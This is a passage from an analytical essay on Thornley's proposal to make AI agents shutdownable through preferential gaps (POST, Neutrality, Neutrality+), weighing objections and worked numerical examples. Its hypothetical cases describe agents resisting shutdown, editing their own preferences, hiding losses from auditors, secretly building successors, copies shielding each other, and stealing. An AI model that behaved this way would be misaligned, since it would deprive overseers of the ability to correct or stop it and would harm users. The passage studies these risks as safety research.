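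This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it affects what developers need to train. Maximality's random choice has to be between whole plans, because an agent that learned to choose at random at every step would be vulnerable to the pump.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent do this without committing to act against its preferences. Roughly, a plan is acceptable if it satisfies Strong Maximality now and did not lose out to another such plan at an earlier stage. The second condition only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose an option it likes less than another available option.

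Petersen's theorems assume that preferences are Suzumura consistent, but not that they are transitive. Suzumura consistency means that a chain of weak preferences never leads back to its start if any link is strict. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality to always leave the agent at least one option.

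The theorems cover naive planners, which pick their favourite plan at each stage and may reconsider later, and sophisticated planners, which reason backwards from what they would do at the end. Petersen proves that if planners of either kind know what every choice leads to and follow his rule, they reach only outcomes that were undominated at the outset. Strong Maximality without the second condition doesn't guarantee this for sophisticated planners.

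He proves that, under uncertainty, a plan is acceptable at one stage exactly when the rest of it is acceptable at the next, so the agent never comes to regret its plan merely because time has passed. The proof for the naive planner, unlike the one for the sophisticated planner, requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Both proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same, and that on each completion the value of a risky plan is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results.

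### Do these rules fill the gaps anyway?

If an agent that follows any of these rules gave up B+ to get A, it will reliably keep A when offered B. Anyone who saw only that last choice would conclude that the agent prefers A to B. If this happened across enough preference gaps, the agent would behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

His answer, in a part of the post that he wrote with Eric Chen, depends on whether the agent foresaw the choices. If it did, they argue, nothing has been lost. B was never acceptable, because B+ was available from the start. A and B+ were both acceptable, and the agent could pick either. They compare the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily.

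The case is different if the offer of B comes as a surprise after the agent has chosen between A and B+. If it then picks A over B because it turned down B+, the earlier choice really has filled a preference gap. Petersen proves that this never happens when the surprise reveals only new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about. When new outcomes appear, he proves that the filling is limited if preference and comparability are both transitive. The agent remains free to choose between at least as many outcomes as there are comparability classes.

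This is because the best outcome in a class is not worse than anything in that class, and there are preference gaps between it and everything in the other classes, so no option the agent passed up can rule it out. Under POST each length is a separate class, so the agent would keep choosing at random between the best short trajectory and the best long one. It could lose only gaps that involve inferior trajectories. These results don't cover cases that combine surprises with chance events, although an agent in the real world would face both.

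Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling". He argued that, for shutdown, we care about what the agent does, not which plans it could have chosen. The agent might settle at the start on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from changing that. Petersen replied that a settled plan is not a complete preference, because the agent might pick the other option if it faced the same choice again. He agreed that freedom to choose at the start is not enough to make an agent shutdownable, and said that the other conditions in Thornley's proposal are also needed.

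Wentworth's objection is stronger than this exchange suggests, because chance events can fill gaps in an agent's behaviour even when it foresees everything. In the pizza example with the invented numbers, if a plan sometimes refuses anchovy and sometimes refuses pepperoni, the pair could accept both swaps slightly more often, in proportions that keep the amount of anchovy fixed. They would then get more pepperoni and less mushroom, which every completion of their preferences ranks as an improvement. So if they can randomise, an undominated plan must make at least one of the two choices the same way every time. It need not do this for both, and nothing determines which one.

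Thornley answers that filling the preference gaps need not make an agent resist shutdown. He argues that outside training, a competent agent always chooses between same-length lotteries, and that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ already has complete preferences over those. Suppose B+, A and B are same-length lotteries with totals of 5, 4.5 and 4. The agent refuses to swap B+ for A, so the money pump never starts. The agent is still neutral because its totals leave out the probability of each trajectory length. It therefore still chooses Allow in the paperclip example.

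How the gaps are filled matters, because the contract would rank a long trajectory above a short one and so give the agent a reason to change the odds between them. Neutrality+ fills the gaps between same-length lotteries and leaves those between trajectories of different lengths. If Thornley is right about the choices that agents face, the remaining gaps never come up in deployment, so no series of trades can exploit them there. This seems to me a better defence than resolute choice, because the agent never faces the money pump and so doesn't need to resist it. But it works only against money pumps for incomplete preferences, and a neutral agent is vulnerable to another kind.

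### A money pump for Independence

Thornley proves that neutral agents violate Independence, and the lotteries in the proof can be turned into a money pump. Lotteries X and Y both yield 1 in a short run. In a long run, X yields 6 and Y yields 5, but Y makes a long run more likely. Z is a long run that yields only 1. The agent prefers X to Y, but it prefers an even mix of Y and Z to an even mix of X and Z.

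Suppose the agent has a ticket that gives it Z if a coin lands heads and X if it lands tails. Before the toss, a dealer offers to replace X with Y for a fee of 0.1, payable only in a long run. The agent accepts because the ticket still yields 1 in a short run, and its average in a long run rises from 1.83 to 2.68 after the fee. If the coin lands tails, the dealer offers to change Y back to X for another 0.1 in a long run. The agent accepts again because it would get 5.8 in a long run instead of 4.9. It then has the X that its original ticket would have given it, but owes two fees in a long run. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets Z, as it would have without the trade, but owes the first fee in a long run.

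Neutrality requires an agent that doesn't look ahead to make both of these trades. An agent that looks ahead will refuse the first, because it knows it would reverse the trade. But if tails will give it a choice between X and Y, it will pay 0.1 before the toss to be bound to Y, even though it could choose Y afterwards at no charge.

Resolute choice prevents both losses. The agent plans to take Y if the coin lands tails, and it sticks to the plan. But taking Y resembles giving up something it values to resist shutdown. If developers train an agent to be resolute in general, it could therefore make that sacrifice to resist shutdown without changing its preferences or building anything to bind itself.

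A more limited kind of resoluteness, which settles only choices where the agent has no preference, would avoid this. Such an agent takes X after the toss, but it is still vulnerable to the new pump. Petersen's rule is limited in the same way, and his theorems under uncertainty don't protect a neutral agent. They imply that a plan acceptable before the toss is still acceptable after it, but the plan to take Y is acceptable before the toss and not after it. The theorems' assumption about probability-weighted averages fails here. In the comments, Petersen says he had not yet worked out how his rule combines with Thornley's dominance principle.

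### Would the agent change its own preferences?

An agent that notices this weakness might change itself to prefer Y to X. Thornley acknowledges that it would then resist shutdown whenever resisting gives it Y and allowing shutdown gives it X. He thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem, for three reasons. Changing its own preferences will probably be difficult and take a lot of resources, and people can make it harder still. A neutral agent will use the method that takes the fewest resources, which will probably be one that people can see, so they can shut the agent down. And an agent that can change itself at will could hardly do better than to make itself shut down immediately unless it gets the very best news, which would be fairly harmless.

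The argument that a small loss deters the agent is weaker here than it was for ordinary resistance. A neutral agent with a better alternative given each length won't resist, however little it would lose by resisting. But a change that binds the agent to Y raises its average in long runs by about 0.94. If the agent bears the loss only in long runs, Neutrality requires it to make the change whenever the loss is smaller than that gain. If it bears the loss at the first timestep of every run, Neutrality no longer determines whether it makes the change. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and weights the two lengths equally will make the change if the loss is less than about 0.47. So the loss needed to deter the agent grows with what it could gain, much like the penalty needed to stop an ordinary maximiser from resisting.

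How visible the change is depends on how the agent is built. An agent that had to retrain its own network would need a lot of computing power, and a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide this just to avoid being shut down. But on Thornley's behavioural definition, any lasting change in how the agent chooses is a change in its preferences, so an agent that works from notes to itself might change its preferences by adding one line. That would take little computing power, and people might never read the line, even though the agent would have no reason to hide it.

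People would also have to notice the change in time, because the agent is willing to act openly because it is neutral, and the change may remove its neutrality. Thornley's reply is therefore most convincing for agents that cannot edit whatever determines their choices, or whose developers check every edit before it takes effect.

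## When could such an agent still resist shutdown?

Neutrality removes one motive for resisting shutdown, which Thorstad describes as trying to extend a run for the sake of future gains. An agent that satisfies Neutrality can still resist for other reasons. Thornley argues that ReSIC, the claim that every way of resisting has a better alternative that allows shutdown, rarely fails. When it does fail, he expects agents to resist "accidentally or else cheaply and overtly".

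### Resisting by coin flip

If allowing shutdown meant a short run for certain and resisting meant a long run for certain, an agent that satisfies POST would resist some of the time. Thornley rules out this case by claiming that a competent agent never gives any length zero probability. This claim is about the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't make POST trivially true. A competent agent could still violate POST by preferring some trajectory of length 2 to some trajectory of length 1.

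The argument relies partly on ruinous bets, but an agent that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero loses very little on average. Suppose the real chance of some run length is one in a million, and the agent accepts a bet that loses $1 million at that length and gains nothing otherwise. Its average loss is $1. If the agent is only offered bets of a few dollars, training will have almost nothing to correct.

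Rounding small probabilities to zero matters because the required behaviour changes abruptly at zero. Suppose the agent loses a paperclip if it resists. Allowing shutdown leads to a short run with probability 1 − ε, and resisting leads to one with probability ε. If ε is positive, however small, Neutrality requires the agent to allow shutdown every time. If ε is zero, POST requires it to choose at random. A trained network may well behave similarly in both cases when they look almost identical. Agents built on language models may not have definite probabilities, and one that reads "you will shut down unless you act" might take this as certain.

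A related difficulty arises in training, because Thornley plans to instil POST with choices between lotteries of different lengths. An agent that never assigns a zero probability would see these as same-length lotteries with extreme odds, and would learn to choose between them at random. A less capable agent may treat the lengths as certain, as the training intends, but it must stop treating them as certain by the time it is deployed. Developers could address both problems by including choices with extreme but uncertain odds, and giving the agent less reward when it accepts a loss to change those odds. The reply therefore works for an ideal agent, but it needs to be tested on real agents in cases where the odds are close to certain.

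### Blocking the button by accident

Thornley imagines a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips and builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts it down. The agent already puts all its resources into paperclips, so it has no better plan that leaves the button clear. If building the factory counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false.

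The agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. Thornley therefore recommends giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. If a project had an independent 5 percent chance of blocking each of four ways, its chance of blocking all four would be about 6 in a million. Making the chances independent is difficult, because one side effect can block several ways at once. A factory that overloads the local power grid, for example, could disable every switch on that grid. The more an agent builds, the more its side effects will overlap.

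The reviewer who commented on the 2024 post raised a harder version of this problem. Avoiding shutdown will often be a side effect of deception that benefits the agent for other reasons. For example, a trading agent might hide its losses from an auditor who would otherwise freeze its account. If hiding them makes more money at every run length, Neutrality requires the agent to hide them. The people who could shut it down then don't know they have a reason to. The reviewer doubted that "incidental" described this well. Extra buttons don't help if nobody thinks to press one. Developers would have to catch the deception some other way or train the agent not to deceive, but Thornley's proposal was meant to work even if such training failed.

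### Survival as evidence of power

Resisting can also change what the agent expects to achieve in a long run. In Thornley's example, the agent treats having resisted and kept running as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make more paperclips. He later adds a cheaper way of resisting:

| | Total given a short run | Total given a long run | Probability of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
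| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Resist* with many resources | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Resist* with few resources | 0 | 11 | 0.1001 |

Allow is better than the expensive form of Resist* given a short run and worse given a long one, so Neutrality doesn't rank them. This can happen even if the agent considers only what its actions cause, because the evidence comes from conditioning on the length of the run. Neutrality+ does worse here because it adds up the expected utilities given each length. If both lengths use the same scale, Allow scores 4 and expensive Resist* scores 10, so the agent reliably resists.

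Thornley suggests that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the low-effort option yields 11. Under Neutrality, this option ranks above the high-effort one, so the agent never chooses the latter when both are available. The low-effort option raises the probability of a long trajectory by only 0.0001 compared with Allow, so it almost always fails.

This reply is weakened because resistance that almost never works is also poor evidence of power. If people would have left the agent running 10 percent of the time anyway, about 999 out of 1,000 long runs that follow low-effort resistance would have happened without it. The agent would have little reason to expect 11 paperclips in them.

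The evidence does matter in this invented example. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being powerful. If it is powerful, resisting always works, and it makes 10 paperclips at the second timestep of a long run. If it is weak, resisting doesn't affect whether it is shut down, and it makes only 2 paperclips at that timestep. If the agent doesn't resist, people leave it running 10 percent of the time, whether it is powerful or weak. If it does resist, it gives up the one paperclip it would otherwise make at the first timestep.

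If the agent resists, its chance of a long run is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Given a long run, its expected total is

(0.2 × 10 + 0.08 × 2)/0.28 ≈ 7.7.

If the agent allows shutdown, a long run is no evidence about its power, so its expected total given a long run is 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Given a short run, allowing yields 1 and resisting yields 0. Neutrality again doesn't settle the choice. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ with equal scales will resist, nearly tripling its chance of a long run, because 7.7 + 0 is more than 4.6 + 1.

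Under the same assumptions, Thornley's resource-intensive option looks less troubling than it does in the table. An agent that expects resistance to work 90 percent of the time learns little when it succeeds. To expect 10 paperclips in a long run after resisting, it would already have to be at least 90 percent confident that it was powerful. It would then expect at least 10.2 paperclips in a long run after allowing shutdown, so Neutrality would require it to allow shutdown. The risk is greatest when resistance works often enough to matter but rarely enough that success is surprising.

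Thornley makes three other points in reply. The first is that allowing shutdown and then not being shut down is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He expects agents to be less certain about people than about their own power, so this news should usually count for more than news about their power. In the invented example, Neutrality would rule out resisting only if this news added at least about 3.1 paperclips to what allowing shutdown yields given a long run.

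He also argues that such evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its abilities and of how people behave, while the resources used up by resisting still matter. The example supports this, because allowing shutdown is better at both lengths once the agent is certain whether it is powerful or weak. If it is certain that it is powerful, it gets 1 and 11 from allowing shutdown and 0 and 10 from resisting. If it is certain that it is weak, it gets 1 and 3 from allowing shutdown and 0 and 2 from resisting. But an agent may never become sure of some relevant facts, such as what people do after they see it resist and fail to stop it, because it will rarely observe them.

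People can also make the agent lose more by resisting. The loss may need to be larger than the token loss that was enough in the original paperclip example. In the invented example, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would resist unless the extra losses across the two trajectory lengths totaled more than about 2.1.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues identified a problem called managing the news, in which an agent arranges in advance to continue after good news or shut down after bad news. In a case Thornley adapts from theirs, an agent that makes money for its user will see the result of a coin toss at the first timestep. On heads, it will make nothing at the third timestep and then shut down. On tails, people will probably shut it down before the third timestep, but if they don't, it will make $3 then.

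Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it if the coin lands tails. (Thornley's text says heads, but his numbers require tails.) The agent makes $2 over the first two timesteps whatever happens, so its options are:

| | Total $2, short run | Total $2, long run | Total $5, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Build robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

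Given a short run, both options yield 2. Given a long run, not interfering yields an average of (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = 2.5, while building the robot yields (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9, or about 3.33. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot if doing so is free. The robot raises the average for long runs only by increasing the share of them that follow tails, since the profit from each result of the toss stays the same.

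The agent can resist shutdown this way only if it commits before the coin toss. Once it has seen tails, there are no poor long runs to average with the good ones. A costly attempt to resist is then worse for every trajectory length, so Neutrality rules it out.

Building a robot would also take resources. If it costs $1 at the first timestep, building it yields 1 in a short run and about 2.33 in a long one. Under Neutrality+, these total about 3.33, compared with 4.5 for not interfering, so the agent doesn't build the robot. Neutrality alone is enough to rule out building it, since not interfering is better at both lengths.

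A smaller cost might not stop the agent from building the robot. If the robot costs $0.25, the total for building it is about 4.83, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ with equal scales builds it. The break-even cost is about $0.42. If tails were worth $300 instead of $3, the break-even cost would be about $42.

The agent might also have a choice between hiding the robot and building it openly. In Thornley's example, a hidden robot costs $1 and carries a 1 percent chance of immediate shutdown, while an open one costs $0.50 and carries a 99 percent chance. Under Neutrality, the agent prefers the open robot despite the near-certain shutdown. As with changes to the agent's own preferences, this preference protects people only if the cheapest method is one they can see.

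The agent may also do better by arranging to shut itself down early if the coin lands heads than by building a robot. Every long run would then follow tails and yield 5, compared with 3.33 for the robot, and adding the robot would gain it nothing more. Thornley considers this kind of self-imposed shutdown fairly harmless, and it is certainly safer than resisting. But it violates the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, and an agent that stopped after merely decent news would be of little use.

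### Creating agents that are not neutral

An agent may create other agents simply because it can get more done with help, and those agents might resist shutdown. When a reader raised this in online comments, Thornley admitted that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent will avoid this. An agent that satisfies POST would still create such agents if doing so looked good enough given each possible trajectory length.

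Thornley gives several reasons to think the risk is manageable. The easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. Making a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a new training process. The original agent would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. It would also be easier for people to watch for attempts to make such agents than for every possible kind of resistance.

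Instead of training a new agent to help it, an agent with internet access could download a model that nobody trained to be neutral, or pay to use one.

Copies of an agent could also protect each other from shutdown while remaining neutral, because each is neutral only about its *own* shutdown. Suppose two copies both want paperclips, and the first can use one paperclip's worth of resources to raise the second's chance of staying on by 0.8. If the second would make 5 more paperclips by staying on, the first gives up 1 paperclip for an expected 4. If the gain is the same however long the first copy runs, Neutrality requires it to protect the second, and the second may have the same reason to protect the first. Developers could avoid this by using one shutdown signal for the whole group and training each copy to treat that signal as the end of its own run.

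An agent that cares about what happens after its own shutdown could still have a reason to create helpers that resist shutdown. If it cares about paperclips that its helpers make later, a helper that resists may be more valuable to it than an obedient one at every run length. Thornley's 2024 post suggests training agents not to care about anything after their own shutdown, which would remove most of this incentive. But this adds a restriction on what the agent wants, and the proposal was meant to need few such restrictions.

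Secrecy can also help a neutral agent for reasons other than avoiding its own shutdown. The reviewer of the 2024 post described an agent that secretly builds a successor that will make paperclips at all costs. If people knew about the successor, they would fight it as well as shut down the agent. Secrecy therefore helps even in cases where the agent keeps running, because people won't fight a successor they don't know about.

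Thornley replied in one discussion that if the agent acts openly and people leave it running, this suggests they are willing to cooperate. In another, about an agent building a dangerous drone, Thornley replied that people who wanted to stop the drone would probably just shut down the agent, so secrecy would rarely help.

The second reply uses the wrong probability. Suppose that if the agent builds its successor openly, people shut the agent down 98 percent of the time, fight the successor but leave the agent running 1.5 percent of the time, and do nothing the other 0.5 percent. Fighting the successor without shutting down the agent is then very unlikely, but *given* that the agent is still running, people fight the successor three times out of four. A neutral agent compares options given each trajectory length, so this conditional probability determines whether secrecy is worthwhile.

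The first reply does address the right probability, since it concerns why people would leave the agent running. If the 1.5 and 0.5 percent were swapped, people would fight the successor in only a quarter of the cases where the agent kept running, and secrecy would be worth less. The reviewer thought it very unclear which reason would be more likely in such rare situations. People could try to settle this by committing, with some small probability, to leave the agent running and not interfere with anything it built. The reviewer considered but rejected this, arguing that if people could make such commitments and get agents to care about them, they could solve the safety problem more simply.

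## Can an agent be useful if it ignores how long it will run?

An agent often has to give something up now to get more later, and Neutrality doesn't determine whether it should. In Thornley's example Exploit or Invest, an agent wants to put as much money as possible into its user's account. Exploit earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, while Invest earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, the agent has a 1 percent chance of shutting down before it can earn anything at the second timestep.

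| | Total given a short run (probability 0.01) | Total given a long run (probability 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

Exploit is better if the run is short and Invest is better if it is long, so Neutrality doesn't rank them, and the choice depends on some further condition. If the agent has no other preference between them, Thornley's Maximality requires it to choose at random, so it will sometimes take $1 when it could have had a 99 percent chance of $3.

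Thornley thinks neutral agents can still be useful, partly because developers can train almost any preferences within each length. He expects at least one set of these preferences to work. But the agent in this example already has the right preferences within each length, since it wants more money for its user. It still needs a way to weigh the dollar that Invest loses in a short run against the two dollars that Invest gains in a long one.

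### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality+ supplies this comparison. Let Uₙ(X) be the expected utility of lottery X given a run of length *n*. If X and Y are lotteries over the same finite set of lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ reliably chooses X over Y whenever

Σ Uₙ(X) > Σ Uₙ(Y).

Unlike an ordinary expected utility, this sum leaves out the probability of each length.

To derive this from Neutrality, Thornley first assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. POST allows this because it only rules out preferences between trajectories of different lengths. By a standard theorem, each length then has a utility function that represents the agent's preferences among lotteries of that length.

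Each of these functions has its own arbitrary unit. We can say that going from $0 to $2 in a short run matters twice as much to the agent as going from $0 to $1, but not yet whether a dollar matters as much in a short run as in a long one. Thornley adapts an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey to fix the units relative to each other.

The Ramsey Yardstick takes two outcomes of one length, A and B, and two of another length, C and D, where A is better than B and C is better than D. The difference in utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D if and only if the agent is indifferent between a coin toss that yields A or D and one that yields B or C.

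For example, developers might want an extra dollar to count the same in a run of one timestep as in a run of two. They would train the agent to be indifferent between these lotteries:

- Early gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩, each with probability 0.5.
- Late gives ⟨0, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩, each with probability 0.5.

The lotteries Early and Late both make the two trajectory lengths equally likely. Early pays the dollar in the short trajectory and Late pays it in the long one, so an agent that is indifferent between the lotteries values the dollar equally in both trajectories.

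Random choice between Early and Late doesn't establish indifference, because it may come from a preferential gap. The developers must also train the agent to respond to every improvement or worsening of either lottery. For example, if Early's dollar becomes $2, the agent must always choose Early. Thornley notes that this is easier than it sounds, because moving probability from one length to another never counts as an improvement for this agent. A lottery gets better or worse only through changes in what it yields given some length.

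No training set can include every such change, so a small gap may remain. For example, the agent might still choose at random after someone adds five cents to Early. This shouldn't do much harm, because most choices don't depend on the exact exchange rate. Invest is better than Exploit as long as a dollar in a short run is worth less than twice as much as a dollar in a long one.

Thornley then adds two conditions. One is Transitivity, which he also assumed in his Second Theorem. The other, Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries (IBIL), is a weak form of Independence. It applies to lotteries X and Y that have the same probability distribution over trajectory lengths. The agent must be indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is indifferent after we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Full Independence, which neutral agents violate, extends this requirement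 to strict preferences and to lotteries with different distributions over lengths.

Thornley proves that, given Neutrality and these two conditions, one pair of lotteries such as Early and Late is enough to determine the exchange rate between two lengths. Any other pair would give the same rate.

The proof of Neutrality+ works by rebalancing. Suppose X has the larger sum. If X is at least as good as Y given every length, Neutrality already implies that the agent prefers X. Otherwise, Y is better given some length, as Exploit is given a short run. Thornley then builds a chain of lotteries that leads from X to Y. With a dollar worth the same at either length, a chain from Invest to Exploit could look like this:

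1. Take a lottery A that makes short and long runs equally likely and yields an average of $0 in a short run and $2.50 in a long one. Invest is as good as A given a short run and better given a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to A.
2. Move $1.20 of A's yield from the long run to the short run. The new lottery, A\*, yields $1.20 in a short run and $1.30 in a long one. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between A and A\*.
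3. A\* yields more than Exploit's $1 given either length, so by Neutrality the agent prefers A\* to Exploit.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

The first step replaces the real odds of 99 to 1 with even odds, which Neutrality allows, so the real odds no longer matter. A's sum, 2.5, has to lie between Exploit's 2 and Invest's 3 so that A is worse than Invest but still has enough utility to beat Exploit at both lengths after rebalancing. With more than two lengths, Thornley moves utility between two of them at a time and uses IBIL to keep the others fixed.

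As Thornley states it, however, IBIL is too strong, because it contradicts the result he uses it to prove. Suppose we mix each of Early and Late, half and half, with a lottery that gives ⟨0, shutdown⟩ for certain. Two thirds of the short runs in Early's mixture now come from the added lottery and yield nothing, so the mixture's average given a short run is about 33 cents, down from $1 for Early alone. Late pays its dollar in the long run, which the added lottery never produces, so the average given a long run is still $1. The sums of the averages are now about 33 cents for Early's mixture and $1 for Late's. Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to prefer Late's mixture, but IBIL requires it to be indifferent.

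We can fix this by applying IBIL only when the third lottery doesn't change the relative odds of the lengths in X and Y. Thornley's proofs use the condition only in such cases, so they still hold. But he expects competent agents to satisfy IBIL by default, and it is harder to expect them to satisfy the narrower condition, which seems natural only for an agent that already ignores how likely each length is.

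### Scales that act as probabilities

If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, Exploit totals 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An expected utility maximiser that thought the two lengths were equally likely would choose the same way, since dividing both totals by 2 doesn't change their order.

Developers can choose other scales. To make the agent act as if a short run were half as likely as a long one, they would train it to treat an extra dollar in a short run like an extra 50 cents in a long run. If they set the ratio at 1 to 99, the scores of Exploit and Invest are proportional to their true expected values, $1 and $2.97. Developers also need to choose scales carefully for lotteries over infinitely many lengths, because otherwise the sums might be infinite.

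The agent maximises expected utility using probabilities of each trajectory length that its actions never change. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance is small, they will still make long-term investments, but they won't waste effort trying to live longer. Similarly, the agent can be patient about money without making sacrifices to run longer.

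The agent doesn't need to believe that it can't affect its run length. Thornley counts this as an advantage over proposals to convince an agent that shutdown is impossible. Such a belief might be hard to instil, and the agent might later discover that it is false or distort its other beliefs to keep it.

If the agent's options have similar effects on how long it runs, and the scales are close to the real odds, the agent loses almost nothing by ignoring those odds. These conditions probably hold for a lot of ordinary work. But fixed scales keep the agent from responding to changes in the odds that it did not cause. Suppose the user announces a 90 percent chance of shutting the agent down before the second timestep. Exploit would still earn $1 and Invest would earn only 30 cents on average, but an agent with equal scales would still invest.

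Thornley makes a similar criticism of designs by Armstrong and by the researcher Koen Holtman. Their agents act as if they were certain to keep running, so they invest for the long term even when shutdown is very likely to come first. Neutrality+ reduces this mistake by giving short runs some weight, but doesn't eliminate it. The user in the example could avoid the problem by asking for the money by the end of the first timestep, which would change the agent's preferences within each length.

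### Work or Steal

Choosing the scales carefully doesn't help when the option that is worse for the user scores higher at every trajectory length, because Neutrality alone then determines the choice. Thornley gives the example of Work or Steal, in which the money-making agent can earn $1 legally at the first timestep or steal $2. People will probably leave the agent running if it earns the $1, but will almost certainly shut it down if it steals. In either case, it will make another $100 if it keeps running.

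| | Total given a short run | Total given a long run | Probability of a long run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.99 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.01 | $3 |

Stealing yields a dollar more than working for either trajectory length, so a neutral agent reliably steals. It gains that dollar but gives up a likely $100, leaving its user $97 worse off on average. An agent that maximised the user's expected balance would work instead.

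This choice has the same structure as the one between Allow and Resist. The agent gives up a dollar if it works and a paperclip if it resists shutdown, and each makes a long run more likely. People welcome an agent staying on by behaving well and fear it staying on by force, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality won't make sacrifices to do either.

Thornley replies that an agent that isn't fully aligned with what people want will sometimes make choices they dislike. This is true under any safety scheme. But here the safety measure itself causes the bad choice, because the same goal without Neutrality would have led the agent to work.

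He also argues that the harm is limited, because an agent that makes a bad choice will still let people shut it down. But that depends on what the agent has already done. People can return $2, but shutting down an agent that has just published its user's medical records won't make the records private again.

His third reply is that people can retrain the agent after shutting it down. They could train it to care about avoiding illegal acts, which would lower the utility of stealing at the first timestep from 2 to 0. Stealing would then yield 0 in a short run and 100 in a long one, while working would yield 1 and 101, so Neutrality would require the agent to work. Thornley thinks developers can repeat this process until they have removed all the bad effects of the agent's recklessness. This would ease a common worry in AI safety, that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical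 try" because a misaligned agent won't allow a second. On Thornley's plan, they would only need to get POST right the first time.

The third reply is the strongest, but "all" is too optimistic. Each round of retraining corrects only the misconduct that someone has noticed and whatever the agent learns to treat as similar. For an agent that values a longer run, the prospect of losing $100 discourages theft, fraud, carelessness and kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to list. A neutral agent lacks this general deterrent, so its goals must penalize each kind of misconduct separately.

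Penalties other than shutdown can still deter the agent from stealing. If the user had to pay a $3 fine for the theft however long the agent ran, stealing would yield −$1 in a short run and $99 in a long one, and the agent would work instead.

### Avoiding damage

A neutral agent can also protect itself from harm that doesn't affect when it shuts down. In Thornley's Cross or Wait example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road now or wait until it is clear, and it will shut down at timestep 5 either way. If it crosses now, it has a 50 percent chance of getting across safely and earning 1 at each of four timesteps. Otherwise a car disables it and it earns nothing. If it waits, it earns nothing at the first timestep and 1 at each of the next three. Crossing yields 2 on average and waiting yields 3, so the robot waits.

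This works because Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal. A robot lying broken in the road has not received the signal, so its trajectory can be as long as a working robot's. If the signal never arrives, that counts as a length too.

The result therefore depends on what people do with a broken robot. Suppose its owner sends the shutdown signal as soon as a car hits it. A collision then leads to a short run that yields nothing, while a successful crossing leads to a long run that yields 4. There is also a tiny chance that the owner shuts the robot down early while it waits, which also yields nothing. Both options therefore yield nothing in a short run, but in a long run crossing yields 4 and waiting yields only 3. Neutrality now requires the robot to cross through the traffic.

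The owner could prevent this by not sending the signal until the planned end of the run. Developers could also train the robot to dislike damage itself. With equal scales, the robot would wait if a collision counted as a loss of more than about 1.

### What a longer run is worth

Thorstad argues that neutral agents perform worse because longer runs are often better and agents should prefer them. In his example, an agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. It has two timesteps by default but can press a button to get three more. Agents with standard training often learn to press the button and collect both available coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad points out that we can make this loss as large as we like by putting more coins within reach of the longer run, since the agent will keep choosing at random.

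Suppose, for illustration, that a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 100. An agent that chooses each half the time averages 51 coins, 49 fewer than if it always chose the long run. If the long run yields 1,000, it loses 499. The number of lost coins has no upper limit, but with two lengths and even odds, the agent never loses more than half of what the better run yields. With ten equally likely lengths, it could lose up to nine tenths.

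Thorstad discusses agents from the experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026). The paper's USEFULNESS score is the fraction of available coins that an agent collects given the length it chose, so an agent can get a perfect score while often choosing the length with fewer coins available. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But to do well on that measure, an agent would have to reliably choose the longer run, which would violate POST. High USEFULNESS scores therefore don't resolve Thorstad's objection.

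He calls the loss a safety tax, meaning performance that developers give up for safety. People may accept such a loss for necessary protections, such as privacy, but he thinks exaggerated fears of shutdown resistance could lead them to accept it needlessly.

The part of the objection about random choice applies only when an agent knows how long each option will make it run. In the grid, pressing the button leads to five timesteps for certain. If Thornley is right that competent agents never have this kind of certainty outside the grid, they won't choose their run length at random there. Cullen and colleagues therefore base their case for ordinary usefulness on Neutrality+, which Thorstad does not discuss. Neutrality+ meets his objection when the agent has little influence over its run length. An agent that will probably run for five timesteps whatever it does can go for the coins that take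 five timesteps to reach, provided its scales give long runs enough weight.

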